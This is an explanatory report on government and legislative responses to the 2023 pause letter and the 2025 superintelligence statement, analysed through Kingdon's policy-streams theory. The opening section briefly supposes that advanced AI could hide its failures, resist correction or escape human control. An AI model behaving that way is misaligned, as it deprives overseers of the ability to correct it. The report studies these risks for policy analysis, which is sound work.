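# How governments responded to the 2023 AI pause letter and the 2025 call to ban superintelligence

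## What did the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement ask for?

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, is a one-sentence call for a ban on building AI that outperforms all humans, until scientists agree that it will be safe and the public supports it. Neither document had legal force, but both put a demand before governments. In September 2026, members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament introduced bills to ban superintelligence.

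The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit organisation with staff in the United States and Europe. Its five founders in 2014 included the physicists Max Tegmark, now its president, and Anthony Aguirre, now its executive director, as well as Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It makes grants, runs public campaigns and lobbies governments about large-scale risks from technology, especially advanced AI. Most of the published signature counts come from the Institute, which has an interest in reporting large numbers.

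Both documents stem from worry about the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system reliably do what its developers and users intend and keep it under human control. Engineers train a very large network on data, adjust it until its outputs look right, and then test the result. They cannot simply read the model's aims from its inner workings, and models develop abilities that nobody planned. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) says that the people building such systems "do not know what capabilities, or risks, the next generation" will have. People can usually notice and correct a weak system's failures, but a system better than its supervisors at nearly everything might hide its failures or resist correction. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner at the University of Montreal who signed both documents, said in the Institute's launch announcement that science has yet to determine how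 to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*; the Institute's website now dates the text to March 2026). Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, made a similar point in September 2026, writing that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*).

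### The letter of March 2023

The letter is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the language model the letter used as its benchmark. It became public on 29 March. The Institute's staff wrote it after consulting Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories had no part in the drafting, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

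The 2023 letter said that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". It posed four questions about the dangers: a flood of propaganda, the automation of all jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control over civilisation. The signatories did not want "unelected tech leaders" to settle such matters. They wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once there is well-justified confidence that the effects will be good and the risks manageable, with more confidence required as the potential effects grow. OpenAI had written that independent review before training, and a limit on the growth of computing power, might become important "at some point", and the signatories replied that this point was "now".

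The 2023 letter called on "all AI labs" to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4. The pause had to be "public and verifiable" and include every key actor. Governments should "step in and institute a moratorium" only if the labs could not bring about a pause quickly.

The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have stopped little AI development. The signatories said they were not asking for a pause on AI development in general, and the Future of Life Institute added in its answers to questions that companies could keep using systems already on the market. Only a handful of developers could train anything larger than GPT-4 at the time. The letter didn't explain how to measure whether a system was "more powerful" than GPT-4. The Institute later suggested using the total computation in a training run, so that a pause could apply to runs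 above some threshold.

The 2023 letter asked laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal trial. The letter's footnote supports this with a looser standard, the principle of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that AI should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". The letter also asked for research to focus on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable, robust and aligned.

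The pause was also only one item on a longer list. In parallel, developers were to work with policymakers on at least seven things:

- new regulatory authorities for AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarking and other ways to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
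- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption

A government could act on any of these without endorsing a pause, which affects what counts as a response to the letter.

The letter appealed to the laboratories first because the Future of Life Institute believed that they wanted to slow down but feared their competitors, and that a joint public commitment would ease that pressure. To the objection that other countries would catch up, the Institute replied that six months was too short for that. Six months was also too short to build regulatory agencies and an auditing industry, and the Institute conceded that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Bengio made the same concession at the launch press conference. He said that six months would not be enough to find all the solutions, "but we have to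 start somewhere", according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement from Mila, the Quebec research institute that he founded.

The proposed six-month pause was partly meant to get attention. The Future of Life Institute hoped it would help "channel the political will" for slower work. In the Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), Tallinn explained that he had supported the letter to make the fears of AI experts known and to see how people responded. By September 2023, the Institute was asking for registration of large accumulations of computing power, audits, and licences that developers would receive only after proving a system safe.

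The Institute's precedents include both pauses and bans. Its FAQ cites the 1975 Asilomar conference. Biologists had halted experiments with recombinant DNA before the conference, and the research continued after they agreed on safety rules there. This is the kind of pause the letter asked for. But the letter's own examples of technologies on which society "has hit pause" include human cloning and changes to the human germline, which many countries have banned.

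The laboratories did not pause. A year later, Aguirre wrote that they had, if anything, sped up. He concluded that safety "will have to be imposed from the outside", and was now addressing lawmakers.

### The statement of October 2025

The Institute's 2025 statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control. It contains no protocols, list of regulatory measures or deadline.

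The 2025 statement's short preamble defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" and says that many leading companies have the stated goal of building it within the coming decade. It lists the fears this has raised, from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security risks and human extinction. It also says the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Common knowledge goes further than wide agreement because people also know each other's views and know that their own are known. A politician who privately shares the worry can then voice it without seeming eccentric.

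The launch announcement and press coverage defined superintelligence more loosely than the statement did. In the announcement, Hardin wrote of AI that outperforms all humans at "most cognitive tasks", which would include systems that don't meet the statement's own definition. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) used "vastly more capable than humans". The difference hardly matters in a petition, but in a statute the definition determines which companies break the law, and the bills of 2026 each had to settle on their own wording.

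The condition about science requires scientists to agree that developers will build superintelligence safely, which is stronger than agreeing that they could. A method that worked in one laboratory would not be enough if researchers expected a competitor to ignore it. The campaign's page for sharing the statement, *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*, has the weaker version in one place, a ban "until it can be made safe and controllable".

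Under the statement, superintelligence would stay illegal without public buy-in, even if every expert thought it safe. The statement does not specify who would declare a consensus or what vote or poll would count as buy-in. The Institute published a US poll alongside it, in which 64% of respondents held that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which seems to count everyone who did not choose the status quo, including the undecided, as an opponent of the race. The 64% figure is a better guide to support for something like the statement.

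The statement also has no addressee. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (Nolan, 2025) presented it to Fortune magazine's readers as an appeal to laboratories. But prohibiting superintelligence takes a state, or several states together, because a company can only refrain from building it. Tegmark told the news agency AFP, in remarks carried by SpaceDaily, that companies should not aim for superintelligence without a regulatory framework, which fits that reading.

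Russell, who signed both documents, objected to calling the 2025 proposal a ban, as most newspapers did. In the launch announcement, he said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement of adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers see a significant chance of human extinction. He has a point, since regulators routinely keep a medicine off the market until its maker shows that it is safe. But drug makers know what trial they have to run. Nobody can yet say what evidence would satisfy the scientists here, so for now the requirement works as a ban.

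### Delay and conditional ban

| | Letter of March 2023 | Statement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | AI laboratories; governments if the laboratories fail to act quickly | None named; only lawmakers can prohibit |
| Object | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence |
| Duration | At least six months | Indefinite |
| Exit condition | None stated beyond the minimum period | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |
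| Enforcement | Voluntary but verifiable; a government moratorium as fallback | Unspecified |
| Signatures at launch | More than 1,100 | More than 700 |
| Latest count | 31,810 | 134,015 |

The 2023 letter asked for a delay, while the 2025 statement asks for a ban with conditions for lifting it. Under the letter, training could resume after six months even if nobody had written the safety protocols. Under the statement, the prohibition continues until those who want to build superintelligence persuade scientists and the public. The letter did set a standard of well-justified confidence, which is close to the statement's condition about science, but the Institute never tied the end of the pause to it.

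The two proposals also affect different people at different times. A pause in 2023 would have delayed work that OpenAI and its competitors could have begun within months. Superintelligence did not exist when the 2025 statement came out, so a company could in principle support a ban on it and carry on with business. That probably made the statement easier to support. But the ban would be hard to apply, because a laboratory that trains a somewhat better model every few months may be on its way to superintelligence, and the statement does not specify at which step the prohibited development begins.

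More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when Fortune (2023) reported on it on 29 March. The Future of Life Institute's copy from 5 May 2023 shows 27,565 signatures, nearly nine-tenths of today's total. The statement started with fewer signatures but grew for longer. It had more than 700 at launch, according to CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern*. A post from the same day, included in the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, gives more than 15,000. The total was almost 65,000 by the end of the month, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) reported more than 120,000 a little over a month after the launch.

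These totals depend as much on how many people a campaign reached as on how many agreed with it. In 2023 pranksters added false names to the letter before its official release, and the Future of Life Institute had to tighten its checks. According to its page of signatories, the Institute now verifies e-mail addresses, filters out duplicates and has staff review the entries. The 2025 statement's total also includes about 5,000 names from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

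The names probably mattered more to politicians than the number of signatures. Scientists and technology executives dominated the 2023 letter, among them Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Its list of prominent signatories included few political figures beyond Andrew Yang, a candidate for the US presidency in 2020, and a retired American diplomat. Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed again in 2025, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field. So did Susan Rice, national security adviser to President Obama, Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and seven former members of Congress from both parties. Steve Bannon, once an aide to Donald Trump, also signed, as did evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit that warns of extinction risk,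 called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. However, the politicians whom the Institute put forward had all left office, so they could lend the demand respectability but could not vote for it.

Both texts suggest that nobody has achieved safe control but that it may be possible. The 2023 signatories wanted public money for safety research and looked forward to "a flourishing future with AI", which they would hardly have done if they had thought the problem hopeless. The phrase "not lifted before" in the 2025 statement implies that the ban could one day be lifted. Individual signatories went further than the wording. The actor Stephen Fry said in the launch announcement that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, no honest scientific consensus on safety will ever form and the ban is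 permanent. Bengio, in the same announcement, spoke of what science must work out "to safely advance toward superintelligence". Both men could sign the statement because it doesn't predict whether the research will succeed.

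## Why would lawmakers want a solution attached to a problem, and what counts as uptake?

The Future of Life Institute attached a demand to each of its two warnings, and political scientists have a theory about why that might help. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes how global, national and local policymakers all face many more problems than they have time for. An official who has to choose among problems may prefer one that already has a worked-out solution.

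The theory comes mainly from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who studied how issues gain and lose attention in the US federal government. He set it out in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), and researchers have since applied it to dozens of other countries.

### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon thought the steps of policymaking could happen in any order, whereas in the textbook picture officials identify a problem, civil servants work out the possible solutions, and the officials choose the best one. He drew on the "garbage can" model of Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, who in 1972 described organisations full of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be the answer". In a passage excerpted in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can*, Kingdon explains that people in such organisations may promote a remedy because it would protect their job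 or enlarge their office. They may find a problem that justifies the remedy only later.

Kingdon divided policymaking into three largely independent streams. The problem stream contains the conditions that people want government to address. How much attention a condition gets depends only partly on how serious it is. A sudden, visible event such as a disaster, known as a focusing event, can draw officials' attention to a problem overnight. But the attention may not last unless the event confirms a worry that was "already in the back of people's minds" (Kingdon, quoted in Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016, *Multiple streams analysis*).

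In the policy stream, researchers, congressional staff, civil servants and interest groups try out proposals on one another in papers, hearings and draft bills, often for years. Kingdon compared these proposals to molecules that collide and combine in a "primeval soup" until a few survive. He called the process "softening up", because repeated exposure makes a strange proposal familiar and gives its authors time to amend it.

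The politics stream concerns whether the people in power want to act. Elections, pressure from interest groups, and shifts in what politicians take to be the national mood can each change that.

Major change becomes likely only when the three streams come together in what Kingdon called a window of opportunity, when officials are paying attention to the problem, have a workable proposal at hand, and have a motive to adopt it. Most windows close before anyone uses them. "Policy entrepreneurs", who may be politicians or leaders of interest groups, try to join the streams in time, and the Future of Life Institute fits the description. Because attention can shift within days and a proposal for major change usually takes much longer to develop, advocates need to have the proposal ready before the attention comes.

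Kingdon also asked which proposals survive the softening up. Cairney and Zahariadis list five criteria from his book:

- technical feasibility, or whether the proposal would work if a government carried it out
- fit with the values of the specialists in the field
- a tolerable cost, which often means a slimmed-down version of the original idea
- acceptance by the public, or by an important part of it
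- a reasonable chance that elected politicians will be receptive

An idea can do well on some of these criteria but not others. A measure with overwhelming public support may still fail because the specialists who would have to design it think it is unworkable.

Kingdon was writing about the United States, where power is split between the president and Congress, so a president can make an issue prominent and still fail to get a law passed. In the UK one party can dominate Parliament, so the government's view of a proposal counts for more. Cairney and Zahariadis think the main concepts still apply to both countries, since officials everywhere are short of time and can understand a problem in more than one way.

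### Wildavsky on problems and difficulties

Aaron Wildavsky, another American political scientist, argued that something is a problem only if it has a remedy. "A difficulty is not necessarily a problem", wrote Wildavsky (2018) in *Policy Analysis Is What Information Systems Are Not*, an essay that first appeared decades earlier. Whether a difficulty is a problem for him depends on whether he can do anything about it and whether trying is worth his while. He cannot go to Mars, for example, and can do nothing about it, so he calls this a longing. He adds that a problem in policy analysis "cannot exist apart from a proposed solution", and that the solution must belong to an organisation with an incentive to act on it.

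Wildavsky was defining the job of a policy analyst. His definition predicts what politicians will do only if we assume that officials lose interest in problems they can do nothing about. Cairney and Zahariadis find a similar idea in Kingdon's theory, which they call partly counter-intuitive. They write that attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution already exists.

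This assumption must have exceptions. The US government began its "war on cancer" in 1971 by funding research, when nobody had a general cure. Governments can nearly always fund research or set up an inquiry, so they seldom face a problem they can do nothing about. It is more plausible that officials will give less time to a problem if the only available responses are slow and uncertain.

### What the evidence supports

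Researchers have cited Kingdon's theory much more often than they have tested it. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis searched for English-language journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or later summaries of the theory. They found 3,459 and counted 334 as real applications because their abstracts said they applied, tested or examined the theory. Of those, 261 used the theory to explain a case and 73 combined it with other theories. More than half dealt with health or governance. Technology was one of several smaller categories that together made up less than a fifth of the total, so researchers have rarely applied the theory to subjects like AI.

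Zahariadis's 2003 comparison of privatisation in the UK, France and Germany provides some evidence for the criteria. He found the same basic process in all three countries, with the streams joining at a particular moment. In the UK, technical feasibility was less of an obstacle to privatising telecommunications than railways, which helps explain why the government's policy had different effects in different industries. This is consistent with Kingdon's first criterion. But Zahariadis is one of the theory's leading proponents, and a comparison of three countries cannot show how often infeasible proposals get through anyway.

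Much of the other research is weaker than its volume suggests. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2017) complains that most scholars apply the theory superficially and do not connect its concepts to their results. Michael Jones and colleagues reviewed more than 300 earlier applications in 2016 and found that researchers used the same terms but did not all define them the same way. DeLeo and colleagues accept much of this criticism and describe an international effort to agree on common hypotheses and test them systematically.

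The reasoning also becomes circular if an analyst calls a proposal feasible because a parliament adopted it, since no case can then count against the criterion. To test the ban fairly, an analyst has to judge its feasibility from the text of the bills and what enforcement would require, before anyone knows the results of the votes.

Sebastian Hemesath and Georg Wenzelburger, political scientists at Saarland University, object more directly that governments sometimes act without a worked-out proposal, whereas Kingdon's followers expect policy change when one is ready. *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* (Hemesath and Wenzelburger 2026) traces this to two kinds of ambiguity. In the usual kind, officials have too much information and too many proposals, and they argue about how to interpret them. In the other, which the article calls epistemic ambiguity, officials know so little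 that they cannot say what the problem is or which data would help.

The article gives the example of a coastal city where the sea level suddenly rises. At first nobody knows the cause, which neighbourhoods are at risk or whether the water will go down again. Once the city has some data, residents can have the more familiar argument about whether to build sea walls or restrict housing. According to Hemesath and Wenzelburger, officials who must act before then will fall back on a rule of thumb. Their main example is the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that a serious possible harm justifies action before there is proof.

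If the article's argument is right, a government might act on superintelligence even though nobody has a finished plan for controlling it. But the argument is theoretical and ends in hypotheses for others to test. It also leaves open which rule of thumb officials will use, since that may depend on their own values, the national culture and the situation. A government that puts innovation first might decide to wait for proof of harm.

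### The ban as an attached solution

The alignment problem fits poorly with Kingdon's and Wildavsky's accounts. The usual advice to campaigners is to offer a remedy with the warning, but here the warning is that nobody has a method for controlling superintelligence. By Wildavsky's definition, the wish for such a method seems closer to his example of a trip to Mars than to a problem.

A ban gives lawmakers something they can do, because they don't have to know how to make a superintelligent system safe if they can stop people from building one. The test of technical feasibility becomes whether inspectors could find a prohibited project and shut it down, rather than whether engineers can align the system. That may also be very hard, but governments have at least some experience doing it with other dangerous technologies.

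Whether a ban seems the natural response depends on how campaigners describe the danger. Knaggård, in *Problem Brokers and the Multiple Streams Framework*, argues that how a problem is framed makes some proposals easier to attach to it and others harder. If campaigners present alignment as an unsolved scientific problem, the obvious government response is to fund more research, which the 2023 letter also requested. If they present the danger as companies racing to build something they cannot control, stopping the companies makes more sense. An official could accept both descriptions and still fund only research.

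The theory and the objections to it suggest three rival predictions about what officials will do.

The first possibility is that lawmakers who come to believe nobody can control superintelligence will want a response, find no technical one, and adopt a ban. If so, the ban should gain support beyond a few committed sponsors, and its supporters should give the lack of a control method as their reason. Their reason matters because a politician might back a ban to address another problem, such as lost jobs. That would be some evidence that bans are attractive, but not that the unsolved alignment problem makes them so.

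A second possibility is that the ban fails Kingdon's criteria and officials choose milder measures. They may agree about the danger but doubt that a ban would work, or think it too costly while other countries carry on. They would then turn to proposals that specialists have already built support for, such as safety tests, incident reports or licences. A law whose sponsors cite the loss of human control but which lets development continue would be strong evidence of this. Some cases will be borderline. For example, a sponsor might narrow a ban until it covers only the very largest training runs, and it would still count as a ban only if it stopped something that developers plan to build.

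The third prediction is that officials accept the diagnosis but don't act on it. They repeat the warning in speeches, hold a hearing, and move on. Kingdon's account makes this quite likely, since attention usually shifts before a proposal is ready. Hemesath and Wenzelburger add that when data is scarce, discussion of a problem tends to stay among experts unless a focusing event or an effective advocate makes it prominent.

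These predictions concern officials who accept the diagnosis. A minister who thinks superintelligence is science fiction sees no problem to solve, so a refusal on those grounds is not evidence for any of the three predictions. Politicians in the same country may also behave differently, since a legislator outside the government can propose a ban without having to enforce it or answer for its consequences. The 2025 statement is also less than a year old, which is a short time by Kingdon's standards. If no country has passed a ban by October 2026, that counts against quick success, but several more years of softening up might still lead to one.

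### A scale of uptake

A government response could be anything from one sentence in a debate to a police raid on a data centre. The seven-grade scale below measures what officials did with the proposed remedy, which was a pause in 2023 and a ban in 2025.

| Grade | What counts | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | A legislator or official refers to the proposal in public, for or against | Someone in government knows about it |
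| Hearing or formal reply | A committee takes evidence on it, or a ministry answers it in writing | An institution has spent time on it |
| Bill introduced | At least one member puts forward a legal text that contains it | It has a sponsor and a wording |
| Committee or floor action | A committee amends or votes on the text, or a chamber debates or votes on it | The people who control the timetable have made room for it |
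| Government endorsement | The president, prime minister or responsible minister backs it | The executive wants it to happen |
| Enactment | It becomes binding law | A legislature, or an executive with the legal power, has adopted it |
| Enforcement | Authorities inspect, penalise or stop a project under the law | The law has consequences for developers |

The lower grades of uptake are easy to reach. Kingdon listed hearings, testimony and legislative proposals among the ways specialists try out their ideas, and he counted the introduction of bills as part of softening up. A member may introduce a bill to start a discussion, without expecting it to pass. Getting committee or floor action is much harder because it needs the cooperation of people who did not write the bill. Signé likewise treats getting a policy onto the agenda and getting it adopted as separate questions, and asks why some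 policies reach the agenda but are not adopted.

A proposal need not pass through the grades in order. In the US, a committee can approve a bill that the president opposes. A British government can endorse an idea before anyone has drafted a bill, and its endorsement would probably help the idea more than a bill from a member of Parliament who is not a minister. American legislators can also add a measure to a bill already in progress, so a ban might become law as an amendment rather than as a separate bill.

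A government response counts as uptake only if it names the document or takes up its particular demand. A law on faked images doesn't count as uptake of the 2023 letter just because it passed a few months later. Even when a response counts, the document may not have caused it, because officials may already have had the same idea or heard it from someone else.

Whether officials accept the diagnosis is a separate question from how far the remedy has got. Take tobacco, which Cairney and Zahariadis say people have seen over five decades as a popular product that brings in jobs and tax revenue, a harmful but legal product that people are free to use, a harmful product that government should regulate, and part of a public health epidemic. Suppose campaigners ask for a ban on cigarettes. The health minister agrees that smoking kills, but writes back to refuse the ban and promises a higher tax and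 warnings on packets instead, which parliament then passes. The minister has accepted the diagnosis and the country has a new law, but the ban has got no further than a formal reply. Similarly, a government that quoted the 2023 letter while setting up an office to test AI models would have accepted at least part of the letter's diagnosis, but the pause would still be graded as a mention.

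## How did legislators and governments answer the 2023 letter?

No government imposed or endorsed the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in March 2023. Two US Senate subcommittees discussed it, British ministers and a group of European legislators answered it in writing, and a member of the California legislature drafted a resolution in favour of it. Over the following year, governments adopted several milder measures, some of which resemble items on the letter's longer list. People still disagree about how much the letter contributed to these measures.

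### First reactions

The subject came up at the White House press briefing the day after the letter was released. Karine Jean-Pierre, President Biden's press secretary, said a "comprehensive process" was already under way to coordinate federal AI policy. The White House also pointed to its non-binding 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which it thought addressed a number of the letter's concerns. Neither comment addressed the proposed pause. Lawmakers said even less, according to TechTarget's *Effort to pause AI development lands with thud in Washington*. Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat who had led a hearing on AI's risks and opportunities earlier that month, had not issued a statement.

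General Paul Nakasone, the head of US Cyber Command, did address the pause that Thursday, when he warned a House Armed Services subcommittee against halting AI development. MeriTalk reported him as saying that the US military had only a "tenuous" lead over China in AI, and that the lead would shrink if American companies stopped. The same objection came up at both Senate hearings that followed.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, also reacted within a day. It urged countries to implement its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states had endorsed in November 2021. The agency claimed that this text already provided all the necessary safeguards, according to Fox News. As in Kingdon's account of policymaking, UNESCO had a finished proposal and used the attention the letter brought to the subject to promote it.

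The British government published a white paper on AI the same day the letter appeared, relying on existing regulators and proposing no immediate legislation. Members of both Houses of Parliament submitted written questions about the letter the next day, and ministers answered on 17 April. Paul Scully, a junior minister for technology, told the Commons that industry voices should take part in the debate and praised British companies such as DeepMind. He then pointed out that people had questioned whether some signatures were genuine (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a page on a site that republishes parliamentary records).

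A member of the House of Lords asked a more pointed question: what plans did the government have to work through the UN Security Council for a six-month pause? The Foreign Office replied that Britain would need to adapt its regulation as AI grew more powerful, but noted that the letter was "not expressly targeted towards the UK or any other government" (Parallel Parliament). This was nearly right, since the letter called on governments only if the laboratories failed to act. Because the letter addressed the laboratories first, a ministry could easily treat the demand as someone else's responsibility. Both answers count as formal replies on the scale of uptake, but that level is easy to reach in Britain, where ministers are expected to answer written questions whatever they think of them.

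### The reply from Brussels

Twelve members of the European Parliament published the fullest official answer, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), also on 17 April. The Parliament never voted on it, although Luke Hurst of Euronews later called it a formal reply from the European Parliament (*Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments*). The twelve mattered more than their number suggests because they came from five political groups and included both lead negotiators on the EU's AI Act, which was then going through Parliament, as well as members who followed the Act for the other groups.

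The members wrote that they shared "some of the concerns" in the letter but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements", without specifying which. They accepted what they called its core message, the need for "significant political attention" to powerful AI. The signatories of the 2023 letter would probably have described its message differently, because their central request was for laboratories to stop training. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two lead negotiators, called the request for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist" but also "another signal we need to focus serious political attention on the issue", according to Fox News.

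The twelve members then made several requests and one promise:

- They promised rules within the AI Act for foundation models, meaning large models that developers can adapt to many purposes.
- They asked President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a world summit on very powerful AI.
- They asked democratic countries to think about systems of oversight, and other countries to show restraint.
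- They asked companies to make their models safer, be more open with regulators and keep control of the systems they were building.

None of this would have stopped a training run. But the members had accepted part of the letter's diagnosis, including a growing gap between AI development and "our ability to steer it", and they could write the law they promised.

### The Senate hearing of April

Two days later, the letter came up at a hearing on military uses of AI held by the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee. Mike Rounds of South Dakota, the subcommittee's senior Republican, described the signatories as "fairly well-respected AI experts and industry leaders", but he thought the greater risk was "taking a pause while our near-peer competitors leap ahead of us" (Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence*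 (2023)). He asked the three witnesses whether other countries would even consider taking a break.

All three rejected a pause. Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, thought it would be "close to impossible" to negotiate a verifiable international pause. He also doubted that the United States would know how to use the time. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, asked what would be different "in five months and 29 days", apart from a lost advantage. Josh Lospinoso, who ran the security company Shift5, called a pause unworkable because adversaries would carry on. Palantir and Shift5 both sell to the armed forces, and at the same hearing their executives urged the Pentagon to use more AI, so their opposition was to be expected.

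Matheny's testimony is more telling because he considered the risks grave. He feared that someone would use large models, probably stolen from an American company, to develop cyberweapons and bioweapons for which there was no reliable defence. He thought the strongest argument for a pause was that the laboratories "need to get their cybersecurity together". He wanted the government to license powerful models and to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry, to make companies report large computing clusters and training runs. For the longer term, he suggested building controls into AI chips that would prevent anyone from training a large model without security safeguards.

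The witnesses objected to the pause with a different danger in mind from the letter's. If the main danger is that China overtakes the US military or steals American models, slowing American laboratories could make matters worse, or at best give them time to improve their security. The letter's concern was that nobody might be able to control the most powerful systems, in which case it matters less which country builds them first. Peters, who joined the hearing late, told his colleagues that he was "not like a robot apocalypse guy" and worried mostly about how fast jobs would change.

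Eric Schmitt, a Republican from Missouri, expressed the general mood when he said, "There is not going to be a pause." He then asked what the government could do through regulation, and all three witnesses accepted that some was necessary. Joe Manchin, the Democratic chairman, had already asked them to submit written ideas within 30 to 60 days to help the committee draft legislation.

### A resolution in California

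The closest thing to a bill for the pause was Assembly Joint Resolution 6 (AJR 6), which the Republican assemblyman Bill Essayli introduced in California on 4 May 2023. Most of its text came almost word for word from the letter, including the reply to OpenAI: "We agree. That point is now" (CalMatters' *AJR 6* (2023)).

Essayli's AJR 6 skipped the letter's appeal to laboratories and adopted its fallback, urging the US government to impose "an immediate moratorium" of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. His announcement described this more loosely as a pause in "AI development" (Office of Assemblyman Essayli's *AJR 6 Urges U.S. Congress, President to Pause AI Development* (2023)), which would cover much work that the letter had not proposed pausing.

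AJR 6 would have had no legal force even if both chambers had passed it. A joint resolution of this kind is a statement of the legislature's opinion, and the clerk would have sent copies to the president and to California's members of Congress. The Assembly referred it to a committee on 11 May, and it went no further.

AJR 6 is the only legislative measure known to have called for the 2023 pause. Similar resolutions in other state or national legislatures may have gone unnoticed. No bill for the pause is known to have come before the US Congress, the UK Parliament or the European Parliament. Members of the European Parliament cannot formally propose laws.

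California's legislature did adopt a different AI resolution that summer. Senate Concurrent Resolution 17, by the Democratic senator Bill Dodd, committed the state to examining and implementing rules on the use of AI. Dodd's office had used an AI system to draft it, and the Assembly approved it unanimously in August, as Pleasanton Weekly (2023) reported. Dodd had introduced it in January, two months before the letter, so it wasn't a response to the letter. But the contrast with AJR 6 suggests that legislators found it much easier to agree on regulation in general than on a halt.

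### The Senate hearing of May

The best-known discussion of the pause took place on 16 May, before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, asked each of the three witnesses whether the signatories were right to call for a six-month pause. Their answers are in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry who had signed the letter, corrected Hawley's description of it, pointing out that it covered only systems like a future GPT-5 and called for more safety research. When pressed on whether he endorsed the moratorium, he said he took the letter "spiritually, not literally". He wanted to stop companies from releasing a model to something like 100 million people without outside review, but he wasn't sure OpenAI needed to pause training its next one. This can't have helped the case for a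 pause, since Marcus was the only witness who had signed the letter.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thought that "the frame of the letter is wrong". He preferred audits, adversarial testing and safety standards to a pause of fixed length, and asked what would happen after six months: "Do we pause for another six?" This was a fair criticism, because the proposal set no condition for ending the pause. Altman conceded that developers might one day find something they didn't understand and have to stop, but he saw no reason to stop yet.

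He also told the senators that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. If that was accurate, the leading laboratory would have followed the pause for a while without agreeing to it. A mandatory pause in 2023 would then have had little effect on OpenAI and mainly held back the companies trying to catch up.

Christina Montgomery, who oversaw privacy at IBM, wasn't sure "how practical it is to pause" and wanted companies to prioritise ethics instead. Hawley asked whether a pause would give companies time to write safety protocols, as the letter had argued. She repeated that protocols should be a priority, and he changed the subject to his preferred remedy, a law letting people sue AI companies for harm.

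The other senators were also more interested in permanent rules. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, thought there was "no way to stop this moving forward". Altman proposed a new agency that would license systems above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence. Marcus suggested safety reviews like those for medicines. The law firm Pillsbury counted Booker, Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham and Peter Welch among the senators who supported a federal AI agency. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, was more cautious, warning that the companies would "run circles around" any number of new agencies if those agencies lacked money and scientific expertise.

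The next day, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that a blanket pause had "turned out to be a nonstarter" and that discussion had moved to standards, licences and audits (CNAS 2023). This is roughly what one would expect from Kingdon's criteria. The senators and witnesses shared some of the worry but thought a pause was not feasible, so they turned to proposals similar to existing regulation of medicines or nuclear power.

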